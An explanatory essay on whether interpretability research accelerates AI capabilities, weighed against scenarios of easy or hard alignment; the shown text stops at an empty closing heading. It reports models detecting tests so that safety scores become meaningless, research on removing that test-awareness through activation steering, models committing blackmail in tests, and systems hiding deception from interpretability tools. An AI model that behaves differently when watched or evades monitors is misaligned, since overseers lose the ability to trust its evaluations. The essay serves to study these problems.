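# Does interpretability research speed up AI capabilities, and what does that cost if alignment is easy or hard?

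## Interpretability, capabilities and how hard alignment may be

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by examining their internal workings. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers, often billions, which an automatic training process gradually adjusts until the program does well at its task. Because people don't set these numbers themselves, a chatbot's developers can know very well what it does and still have little idea how it does it. Many interpretability researchers want to understand how such systems work so that people might catch a dangerous tendency before it does any harm.

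Engineers could use knowledge from interpretability research to build more powerful AI, and to build it sooner. Researchers disagree about how much this happens and whether it should worry anyone. The dispute is partly about interpretability itself and partly about how hard it will be to make very capable AI do what people intend, because that difficulty determines how much it matters to have less time to work on the problem.

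### What interpretability researchers do

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers record these numbers and look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning. They can then alter a pattern and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. "Mechanistic" interpretability has the more ambitious goal of identifying the actual computations. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy by the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to reverse engineering an unknown and possibly unsafe computer program. The company hopes for something like a code review, in which auditors either find the unsafe parts of a model or gain strong grounds for trusting it.

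Everyday practice can be much cruder. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of course in his mechanistic interpretability team, describes a case from Anthropic. The company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none at all. Unfortunately Sonnet was also far better than earlier models at telling a test from real use, so the perfect score meant little. Anthropic's researchers took one prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and recorded the activations that each produced. Subtracting the second list from the first gave them a rough numerical stand-in for the idea "this is a test":

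v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtracted v from Sonnet's activations during the misalignment tests. Sonnet seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, and the testers could measure its behavior again.

Nanda observes that the field had spent years on near-complete reverse engineering, but what worked was a subtraction on a single pair of prompts. His own team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that splits activations into many components, each meant to represent one recognisable concept. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods beat them when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. "Interpretability" therefore covers both deep theories of how networks compute and quick tricks with activations, and there is no reason to expect the two to help capabilities equally.

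### Capabilities, alignment and spillover

Capabilities are what an AI system can do across general tasks, whether or not it does what people want. Anthropic counts any work that makes systems better at tasks in general as capabilities research, including work that makes language models more efficient. Developers can raise capabilities by spending more on computation or by finding better methods. The gain in capability per unit of computation that comes from better methods is called algorithmic progress. Interpretability could contribute mainly to algorithmic progress.

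Alignment means getting an AI system, even a very capable one, to pursue what its developers or users intend. A highly capable system can still be badly aligned, and this gets harder to spot as capabilities grow. Anthropic compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily sees a novice's bad moves but a novice has little chance of seeing a grandmaster's.

Spillover is the contribution that interpretability research makes to capabilities. Many writers call it a "capabilities externality", after the economists' term for an effect on people outside a transaction. The research can produce an insight that directly improves capabilities, motivate someone else's new method, or provide a tool that speeds up development.

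A direct insight would be an interpretability finding that itself makes networks perform better or use less computation. For example, networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. Someone who worked out exactly how this happens might also see how to build a network that does the same job with much less computation, in which case the same finding would advance both safety and capabilities.

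Interpretability research can speed up capabilities indirectly, by motivating engineers to design new kinds of network. For example, interpretability researchers discovered that language models contain induction heads. An induction head is a component of the model's attention mechanism, the part that draws on earlier text. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or a piece of one) and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the text reaches "Mrs" a second time, the induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". An engineer who reads about this may wonder whether a component that needs less computation could do the same thing, and design a new kind of network around the idea. It is hard to say how much credit the original discovery deserves, because the engineer might have had the idea anyway. The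 relevant measure is the research's counterfactual contribution, which is the part of the advance that would have come later, or not at all, without it.

Interpretability tools can speed up capabilities work even if they produce no new ideas about networks. Developers improve a model through repeated rounds of training it, testing it, working out what went wrong and changing something. A method that reveals whether a model has learned a certain concept, or which of its parts cause a fault, shortens each round, even if the method was meant for catching deception.

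All of these effects could grow as interpretability improves. Researchers who understand a network well enough to find hidden deception would probably also see ways to improve it, which is one reason some in the field advise sharing the most sensitive findings privately before publishing them. A small spillover so far is also weak evidence about the future, because the methods may not have been good enough yet to help anybody much.

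### A spectrum of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, posted a diagram of how hard it might be to make AI safe. The horizontal axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". (P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Curves show how different camps spread their probability along the axis. In the diagram, difficulty is an unknown fact about the world, and a sensible person holds a range of beliefs about it.

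*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates the labour behind the labels on Olah's axis, largely by asking language models. It gives 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe, about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme, and only 3,000 to 6,000 so far for P versus NP. Beyond Apollo, then, the axis must represent the need for a new way of thinking, which more money and staff do not reliably produce, rather than the amount of labour. The essay estimates that AI safety has received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work to date, and rates the problem as harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. These figures are very rough, and are useful mostly for showing how wide a range of difficulty the phrase "alignment is hard" can cover.

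*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns Olah's picture into a scale. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Two breaks divide the scale into easy, intermediate and hard worlds. Above level 3, good behaviour under human evaluation no longer shows that a system is safe. Above level 7, a sudden jump in a system's abilities makes earlier alignment techniques useless. The essay calls this jump a "sharp left turn", a term from the researcher Nate Soares.

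| Level | What would be enough | Why less would fail | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensible instructions and goals | (nothing less to try) | Easy |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | Crude instructions miss unusual cases | Easy |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: an AI supplies further feedback in the manner of a human rater | Human ratings are too few and too unclear | Easy |
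| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they could not check alone | Systems learn to look good to human raters | Intermediate |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved | Oversight without their research falls short | Intermediate |
| 6 | Oversight using advanced interpretability | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour | Intermediate |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Systems change their internal processes to evade interpretability tools | Intermediate |
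| 8 | A theory, in advance, of how AI systems generalise | Trouble comes too fast, or too late, for experiments | Hard |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | No change to deep learning makes it safe | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle | Hard |

In easy worlds, ordinary training is enough if developers apply it carefully. Intermediate worlds require new techniques that people can develop with effort. In hard worlds, even an intense effort may fail. Anthropic similarly divides scenarios into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic, but with slightly different borders. It places further work on Constitutional AI in "medium-easy" worlds, while that technique is at the top of the easy range on the ten-level scale.

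*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* orders its levels without measuring the distances between them, though it suggests that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. It ranks techniques by which problems they would solve, not by how easy they will be to develop, so good interpretability might arrive before good scalable oversight. The true level of difficulty may also not be apparent early, because level 2 or 3 methods may be enough for today's model but not for its successor.

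### Where interpretability falls on the scale

Interpretability-based oversight is level 6, in the upper half of the intermediate worlds. At this level, a system that understands its situation learns to deceive its supervisors even if they judge all its behaviour perfectly. Overseers, human or AI, therefore need evidence from inside the system, so they look for internal processes that correlate with deception and penalise them in training. One candidate is a suspicious amount of computation on a simple question, since working out what supervisors want to hear may take more computation than just answering. Anthropic reached a similar placement in a different way, calling mechanistic interpretability its best bet in "medium-hard" worlds.

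Interpretability could also help outside level 6, by showing which level is the true one. If a future model passes every behavioural test, including tests that tempt it to misbehave, Anthropic points out that this could mean either that alignment was easy or that alignment is at one of the hardest levels and the model is deceiving everyone. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible by other means and "merely very difficult with interpretability". If alignment is hard, evidence from interpretability might persuade governments and companies to stop.

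The harm from spillover also depends on how hard alignment is. Spillover is measured by the timeline shortening, which is how many months earlier dangerous capabilities arrive because of a piece of research. If an interpretability finding shortens the timeline by two months, the loss may hardly matter in an easy world, because ordinary training would have worked anyway, but for the same reason the finding adds little safety. At level 6, the finding may be part of what makes alignment succeed, and that could be worth losing two months. In a hard world, those months might be badly needed, because some alignment work must be done in sequence and adding people does not make it finish much sooner. The break-even shortening for a piece of research is the point at which the harm from lost time equals the safety benefit, and two months can be well below it in one world and well above it in another.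 The ten-level scale even allows for a technique that falls short of the true level to advance capabilities more than safety.

### Disagreement about which world is real

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and experts still disagree. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he expects current methods to be enough. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", partly because one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail in tests, fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

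This is the same model whose perfect score Nanda distrusts. Leike is aware of the objection, and Anthropic used interpretability methods to estimate how much its models' awareness of being tested inflates the results. His best guess is that the effect is real but small compared with the progress. The optimistic reading of current models therefore already depends to some extent on interpretability. It also depends on people still being able to read and understand what these models produce, and Leike concedes that this has so far kept alignment research "on easy mode".

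His colleague Evan Hubinger gives much more weight to this last point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. But he argues that this is weak evidence about the difficult cases, because the misaligned models seen so far have been easy to catch. They often wrote out their bad intentions in plain text. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is a problem on the scale of the Apollo program.

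The gap had not closed by the second half of 2026. In a debate that August (transcribed in gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic writers, said he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, raised his hand to signal strong disagreement. Three months later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

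## The case for accepting the spillover

Researchers who accept the spillover from interpretability give two independent reasons. Chris Olah has argued that interpretability will speed up capabilities only if it changes how people build AI, and that the same change would make alignment easier. Paul Christiano has argued that safety research of every kind is too small a part of the field to speed it up much. Olah allows for a large acceleration but expects a large benefit to come with it, while Christiano's argument requires only that the acceleration be small.

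### Deliberate design and trial and error

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes Olah's thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. Olah, who was then leading Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI, replied that the description was pretty accurate. Hubinger wrote that interpretability probably does speed up capabilities, and that Olah agreed this was a downside but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh it.

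The bet was about how engineers improve neural networks, which they mostly did by trial and error, keeping whatever scored higher on a benchmark. Some had automated this with neural architecture search, in which a program generates and tests network designs. Olah wanted the field to move to deliberate design, in which engineers use interpretability tools to find out why a model works and use that knowledge to improve it.

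Olah thinks interpretability speeds up capabilities only if deliberate design beats these cruder methods. If it does, engineers will adopt it for its better results and end up building systems whose workings and likely failures they understand. If it doesn't, interpretability won't speed up capabilities. The field will then miss out on deliberate design but keep the other uses of interpretability, including auditing trained models before their release. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists the benefits in Olah's order of importance and puts auditing first, so the use he ranks highest does not speed up capabilities.

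Olah also expected engineers to become less tolerant of gaps in their understanding. He compared them to bridge builders who have only ever piled up wood and so may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure properly, they notice when nobody has done it. Similarly, if engineers routinely understood part of each model, the part they didn't understand might start to alarm them.

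In 2019 Olah thought deliberate design was a long way from outperforming trial and error. His team had studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found that the neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form together in one place. An engineer who wanted the network to handle curved surfaces better could try adding neurons there. This is much more guidance than an ordinary experiment gives, which is usually little more than whether the error went up or down. But while Olah's team was thinking about where a few extra neurons might help, somebody else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

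Olah therefore expected interpretability to help safety well before it sped up capabilities. He said he would be "a bit more cautious" about arguing this way if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. The best candidate he could name for a capabilities success was some work on the checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks tended to leave in their pictures. He thought even that work had less to do with improving benchmark scores than with getting models to do what people intended.

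Under this condition, evidence could count against the argument, but Olah didn't say how much acceleration would change his mind. A finding's effect may also become visible only after others have built on it, when it is too late to withhold it.

### Understanding a model and understanding a method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, distinguished two kinds of understanding. He thought that understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model was great for safety, while understanding why an architecture or learning algorithm works well did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. He expected the field to learn about architectures and algorithms anyway, but thought that understanding of trained models might not come without people like Olah pushing for it.

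Interpretability researchers may not be able to avoid most of the spillover by studying only trained models. Olah doubted that this work could be kept separate from architecture design, because many people expect an understanding of trained models to lead to better architectures. The year before, he had asked machine-learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all wanted steps they could take to improve their own models. Olah concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could offer such steps, and that it would start helping capabilities at the same point. The results that draw the most researchers into interpretability would therefore also be the ones with the most spillover.

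Olah's argument has a gap, however, because tools that shorten each round of testing could also help engineers who keep guessing rather than switch to deliberate design. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, separates improvements within the current paradigm, such as small adjustments to existing architectures, from the discovery of a new one. Its author guesses that most interpretability research is badly suited to the small adjustments, because engineers already test changes too fast for current tools to add much. But the essay also includes a counterexample from another forum member, who pointed out that tools for visualising training often do speed up this testing. In that case, the field accelerates somewhat without the improvement in engineering culture that was supposed to make up for it.

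### Shorter but safer roads

Hubinger defended Olah's bet by describing many possible paths to AGI, which differ in length and in how easy the resulting systems are to align. On this view, interpretability opens new paths to systems that are easier to align, though these paths may be shorter or longer than the existing ones. If developers take the shortest path available regardless of safety, a new path that is both shorter and safer is a gain, because they will take it instead of a more dangerous one.

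I think this argument is most convincing to someone who already expects developers to race. It is less convincing to someone who thinks people would use extra time before advanced AI well, because losing much of that time for a small gain in safety could leave too little for alignment work that has to be done in sequence. Hubinger guessed that transparency makes successful alignment more likely, but said it was unclear by how much.

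Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, thought the matter was simpler. Another commenter, Raemon, had called Olah's reasoning clever and said its cleverness made him wary. Shah replied that it looks clever only to people who sort all research into capabilities and alignment. He argued that people build useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately. If they put parts together at random, the result either doesn't work or has unintended side effects. Shah considered this true of practically every field of science and engineering, so he thought it was obviously good for people to understand AI better, even if AGI arrives sooner as a result.

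On Shah's view, it makes little sense to subtract a spillover from the safety benefit of understanding, because the same understanding makes a system both useful and well behaved. One objection is that AI developers have got very far without knowing much about what happens inside their models. Shah anticipated this, saying that random assembly only seems to work well in AI because outsiders don't see the failed attempts. That is a fair point about how much effort trial and error takes, but the successful attempts still produce powerful systems that nobody understands. Developers can therefore keep building useful systems for a long time without understanding them, even if Shah is right that good engineering eventually needs that understanding.

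### The danger of understanding only part of it

Raemon worried that some understanding might be more dangerous than none. He imagined a world in which completely opaque methods can never reach general intelligence, but moderately well-thought-out designs can, though they aren't reliable enough to align. Interpretability research would then help people build general intelligence, when their inability to build it was all that had kept them safe.

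Hubinger thought this unlikely. Evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods can evidently produce it, and they were already proving powerful in 2019. His reply is stronger now, because developers have since made their networks vastly more capable without needing to understand them in detail. But he conceded that general intelligence might be much harder to reach without understanding. Raemon's worry then becomes that partial understanding could bring dangerous systems sooner, before anyone has the fuller understanding needed to make them safe.

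Partial understanding of a network may also help capabilities more than safety. An engineer who understands 5% of a network may find a wasteful component and remove it, making the network slightly better. An auditor who has checked 5% of a network for deception can't call it 5% safe, because the deception may be in the rest. Ben Pace, another commenter, similarly argued that in computer security, a little more transparency doesn't bring a little more security. He added that a large body of code written without security in mind is very hard to secure, even when people can read it.

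Olah's own forecast gives this objection some support. He expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human performance, because stronger models seemed to form clearer concepts. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to become increasingly alien to people. Interpretability would remain useful up to AGI but perhaps not far past it. Engineers would gain the design insights as systems approached AGI, but overseers' tools would weaken just as the systems became most dangerous. Hubinger hoped that overseers with AI assistance could keep up.

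Commercial incentives can also make partial progress harmful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. This can happen because other people bear most of the damage from a failure. As an invented example, suppose a release would earn the developer a profit of 10 and produce a total benefit of 40 for society, including the developer. A disaster would do 1,000 of damage in total, of which the developer would bear 50.

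| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result from release | Decision | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | Hold back | 0 |
| 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | Release | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| 2% | 10 − 1 = 9 | Release | 40 − 20 = 20 |

Research that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% leaves society worse off, because the developer now releases the system. Further research that cuts the risk to 2% makes the release worthwhile for everybody. Guest and colleagues recommend rules that would let a regulator block releases that leave society worse off. They don't conclude that anyone should stop working on alignment, which they take to include mechanistic interpretability, and they expect that work to be highly beneficial if governments and funders deal with such problems.

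Shah was suspicious of this reasoning. Understanding AI better directly makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want. Raemon's danger is indirect and depends on further assumptions about which systems are possible and how close people are to building them. Shah thought an effect should quickly get less weight with each extra step in the argument. He also thought Raemon's model implied too much. If every path to safe AI passes through a stage at which AI is capable but unsafe, then people will reach that stage first and die there. The best plan would be to rush through it, or to work in secret until the safe version was ready.

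But people don't have to die in the valley if a government or a cautious developer can stop dangerous systems from being built or released. Raemon's model therefore leaves more hope than Shah allowed. Shah also did not expect his own view to hold if AI abilities jumped suddenly. The hard worlds on the ten-level difficulty scale begin with such a jump, so his argument is weakest in the worlds where a mistake would do the most harm.

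Even if deliberate design did win, the networks it produced might not stay understandable. Suppose interpretability researchers discover how to build a network that is both cheaper to run and easier to read. Other engineers will combine it with their own designs and tune it by trial and error, keeping each change that improves the results, including changes that make the network harder to read. After enough rounds, nobody may understand it any better than its predecessors. This would not happen if engineers kept needing to understand the network in order to improve it. Olah's bet therefore requires interpretability to remain a better way of improving networks than trial and error. If interpretability produced one insight and engineers then went back to guesswork, capabilities would have sped up with very little gain in safety.

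### How much can safety researchers speed things up?

Christiano set out the argument from size in January 2023, in the comments under the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. In the interview, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes capabilities and alignment as "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other. Christiano disagreed with the suggestion that more capable AI is safer AI. He wrote that what matters is how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability. He argued that the weak systems of the day were never going to kill anybody, so replacing them sooner with strong ones doesn't help.

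Christiano did agree with Altman that a lot of safety work also makes AI more useful. Some people in AI safety concluded that they should avoid all such work and try to delay AI. Christiano thought this would be a bad trade because they would give up the realistic approaches to safety for only small delays.

He supported this with rough estimates. If 10% of researchers work on safety and none of them worries about spillover, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding 10% more capabilities researchers would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because adding researchers has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

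If dangerous capabilities are ten years away and progress is 1% faster throughout, they arrive about five weeks early. That 1% is the upper end of Christiano's estimate for all safety research combined, and interpretability is only part of that research. He also guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 may have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

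Christiano called the percentages a rough argument from general principles and told people to look at the facts in any particular case. His numbers describe an average, which can mislead if a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. A hundred interpretability papers might do nothing for capabilities and the next might halve the cost of running a large model. It is hard to estimate the chance of that from the number of people in the field.

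Another commenter pressed him on this point, arguing that safety researchers are unusually good at thinking about what AGI would look like and at finding designs more interesting than "stack more layers". The commenter cited Christiano's own work on human feedback as an example and suggested that mechanistic interpretability might become another by inspiring better architectures. Christiano answered that safety researchers do have many such ideas but that most seem irrelevant to progress. He thought the field keeps overrating clever ideas and underrating the simple step of spending more money on bigger models. Where people concerned about safety had accelerated AI, he said, it was almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They did that on purpose, expecting a big advance in capabilities, so it wasn't spillover from safety research.

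If Christiano is right about clever ideas, interpretability would do little to speed up capabilities, but Olah's hope for deliberate design would also be unlikely to come true. The field would have no strong reason to take up careful engineering if it could gain more by buying computers. Evidence that strengthens one of these two defences of interpretability will therefore tend to weaken the other.

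*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* attacks Christiano's argument, made in defence of RLHF, that other people would have developed the method anyway. The essay calls it dangerous to think that advancing capabilities hardly matters if somebody else would soon do the same work. It argues that the harm is much greater than it may appear, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify causing it. There is a real risk that many groups will each excuse themselves this way while their contributions add up. But the estimate of less than 1% already covers safety researchers as a group, so anyone who rejects it has to show that the total is wrong.

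### Trading safety against acceleration

The main reply to Christiano under the Altman interview came from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to explicitly aim to avoid improving general capabilities, and to measure whether they had succeeded. He thought plenty of topics would pass this test, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models and research on transparency, which includes interpretability.

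Christiano thought that a rule against spillover would lead people to choose the wrong projects. Imagine two that take similar amounts of labour. One produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and the other produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. Someone who insists on zero spillover has to choose the first project, though Christiano considered it the worse of the two. He proposed to judge research by something like

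value = S − X × A

where S is the progress on safety, A is the acceleration of capabilities and X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. The harmless project then has a value of 1 and the mixed one a value of 10 − X. The mixed project is better if X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10 it is still worth doing, but less so than the harmless project, and above 10 it does more harm than good. With A measured in months, the break-even shortening is S divided by X.

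Christiano didn't give a value for X. He said the question should be quantitative, and that he hadn't seen a reasonable rough calculation that supported putting so much emphasis on spillover. But the argument depends heavily on X, and someone who expects alignment to be hard may set it very high.

Hendrycks accepted that the underlying aim is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but his main concern was the people who would use the formula. He argued that researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, have large incentives to make models more powerful, and are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do is right, so they can use a formula with an unknown X to justify almost anything. A simple rule against measurable gains in capabilities is harder to bend, even if it sometimes forbids a good project. Christiano replied that such strict rules make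 sense in some situations, but that most of the good arguments for them don't apply here.

Guest and colleagues come closer to Hendrycks in their advice to governments and foundations, though for a different reason. They recommend funding work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, mainly because companies will pay for useful work anyway. As these funders spend more, they will run out of projects with the highest ratios and should move on to ones with lower ratios. This is sensible advice for deciding where to spend public money, but it doesn't show that a researcher at a company should drop a project that would do a lot for safety just because it also makes AI more useful.

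### Is a more valuable product a more capable one?

Part of the disagreement was about the word "capabilities". Christiano pointed out that companies hold back AI products because the products are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods. Research that made models more robust or more honest would remove those obstacles and be very valuable commercially. If this counts as spillover, almost all useful safety research has some. He complained that people seemed to be calling anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term a capability, which he found much too vague.

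Hendrycks answered that by general capabilities he meant abilities that help with a very wide range of tasks, such as reasoning, planning, prediction and following clear instructions. He didn't count commercial value. He agreed that companies are more likely to deploy a system that seems safe, and that this could bring dangerous AI closer, but he thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. People who worried about every indirect effect would have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, because even discussing them attracts investors.

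Commercial effects can be larger, as one of Hendrycks's own examples suggests. He blamed an alignment team at OpenAI for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. He thought ChatGPT would have come out much later without it. InstructGPT fails his test directly, because following instructions is on his list of general capabilities. But most of the harm he described came afterwards, as Google became more competitive and billions of dollars went into rival efforts to build AGI. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT, free and open to the public. He noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research without publicizing it.

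Interpretability could have commercial effects of this sort without raising benchmark scores. If a company could show a hospital why its model had recommended a treatment, the hospital might buy a product it would otherwise have refused, and the company would have more money for its next model. Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive should include this effect, whatever it is called. It is much harder to measure than a change in a model's accuracy, and Shah would presumably give it little weight because several steps separate the research from the harm.

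Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about interpretability's direct effects on capabilities, but not in the way their general positions would suggest. Hendrycks, who wanted the strict rule, said he couldn't name a single leading model that was more accurate because of interpretability research. Christiano, who thought spillover mattered little, said that interpretability's spillover was often far from zero, especially when the work explained a lot about what models were doing internally. Both could therefore support interpretability, though only Christiano had to accept some spillover to do so.

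Hendrycks's support is conditional, though. Adversarial robustness research aims to protect models against inputs designed to fool them. Hendrycks said that if it became the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else. By the same rule, safety researchers should leave interpretability if it became the best way to make models more capable. Olah said he would grow more cautious at the first signs of acceleration, but he also thinks the rest of the field will finally begin trying to understand what it builds when deliberate design succeeds. Safety researchers who followed Hendrycks's rule would leave at that point.

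## The case that spillover can outweigh the benefit if alignment is hard

Christiano's formula treats safety progress as a single quantity, so enough of it can always make up for some acceleration of capabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about alignment, thinks this kind of reasoning usually goes wrong. Adding people speeds up some kinds of alignment research but hardly affects others. If alignment is held up by research that more people can hardly speed up, doing more of the other kinds can't make up for the lost time.

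### A toy model of lost time

Soares explains this with a simplified model. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (In his more realistic version, 1,800 people take ten years, because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time.) The other 100 person-years are serial research, made up of four parts that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them. Four people could do the parts at the same time and finish in 25 years.

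If AGI is 26 years away, the serial work can finish with one year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. When AGI arrives, the people on the serial parts have each done only 24 of their 25 years, so alignment fails even though 996 of the 1,000 person-years are finished.

In this model, Christiano's exchange rate X has no fixed value. The first year of shortening does no harm, but no amount of parallel work can make up for any further shortening, so the break-even point is exactly one year.

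Real deadlines are unlikely to be so sharp. Even in the model, losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. The serial work would still be finished in time if AGI were 40 years away, and would not have been finished anyway if it were ten years away. Someone who is unsure of the date should therefore measure the loss by the probability that AGI would have arrived in that two-year window. This may be only a few per cent, but that is a large risk if human survival is at stake.

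Many researchers now expect AGI far sooner than 26 years from now. Soares also expected it sooner, but he thought that if things go well for humanity, it will probably be because AGI took longer than he expected. On that view, the example is still relevant, because it makes sense to plan mainly for the scenarios with more time, which are the ones in which saving a year or two could matter.

### Why extra people might not help

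Soares expects a lot of serial work because he thinks alignment researchers still lack the right concepts. He doubts that anyone could produce something like Einstein's general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic ideas. He also thinks scientific fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, until a younger generation learns the techniques and finds a new way of looking at the problem. If alignment needs three of these generational shifts, even an enormous effort in the last five years before AGI will probably fail.

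Soares has also noticed that the leading alignment researchers don't speed each other up. Talented newcomers tend to start new research programmes, and he sees no way in which Yudkowsky's work and Christiano's help each other. If every programme would take 30 years to succeed, starting more of them would not bring a solution any sooner. Soares tried several ways of getting such people to work in the same direction, but none succeeded.

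Some programmes will be shorter than others, so starting more of them improves the chance of finding a short one. Soares agrees that this helps a little. One commenter thought it could help a lot if a few attempts are far more valuable than the rest, but accepted that even the best attempt may need a minimum amount of time.

Another commenter pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical science, while engineering speeds up dramatically in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. That is a good answer if alignment is hard. But in the easy and lower intermediate worlds, developers mostly need to improve methods they already have, so more people and money should help.

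Better tools could also turn serial work into parallel work. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI argued that progress can be limited either by the amount of research effort or by the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up the work and combine the results. For example, engineers improving a robot factory have to test one change after another, but with an accurate simulator they could test many at once. Teams of AI agents are another such technology. Agents may also finish each step faster than people do, which would shorten even work that nobody can divide. Soares's 25 years could therefore shrink a great deal. But these tools come from progress in capabilities, so they help only if they arrive well before the dangerous systems.

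For this reason, some people care less about the total time left than about the time just before superintelligence. One commenter on Soares's model focused on the interval between when people understand roughly how AGI will work and when AGI becomes superintelligent. The commenter guessed that each doubling of that interval might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. A spillover that brings both dates forward equally would leave the interval unchanged. Another commenter replied that the interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of.

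### Two units of alignment for one of capabilities

Researchers sometimes defend work that has spillover by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. This defence resembles differential technological development, the wider idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that improve safety. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

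Soares rejects the defence in most cases. He thinks people who offer two units of alignment for one of capabilities are usually giving up time needed for work that must be done in sequence, in exchange for work that can be done in parallel. In his toy model, gaining 900 person-years of alignment research isn't worth losing two years, so we can't judge a two-to-one trade without knowing which alignment work the two units are.

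He makes exceptions for research whose safety progress is serial. He is much more positive about agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, even though a breakthrough there might also advance capabilities. Suppose a project brings AGI forward from 26 years away to 24 but produces a shortcut that cuts each serial part of the safety work from 25 years to 22. The spillover is worth it because the margin grows from one year to two.

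The argument also assumes that capabilities research has no serial bottleneck of its own. One commenter asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building AGI. If AGI also depends on a few slow serial steps, an interpretability tool that only speeds up parallel work, such as routine testing, would hardly bring AGI closer. The commenter guessed that Soares expects AGI to need few further serial steps, or none. Someone who thinks existing methods will lead to AGI with more computation and steady refinement has reason to agree.

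### Is interpretability serial or parallel work?

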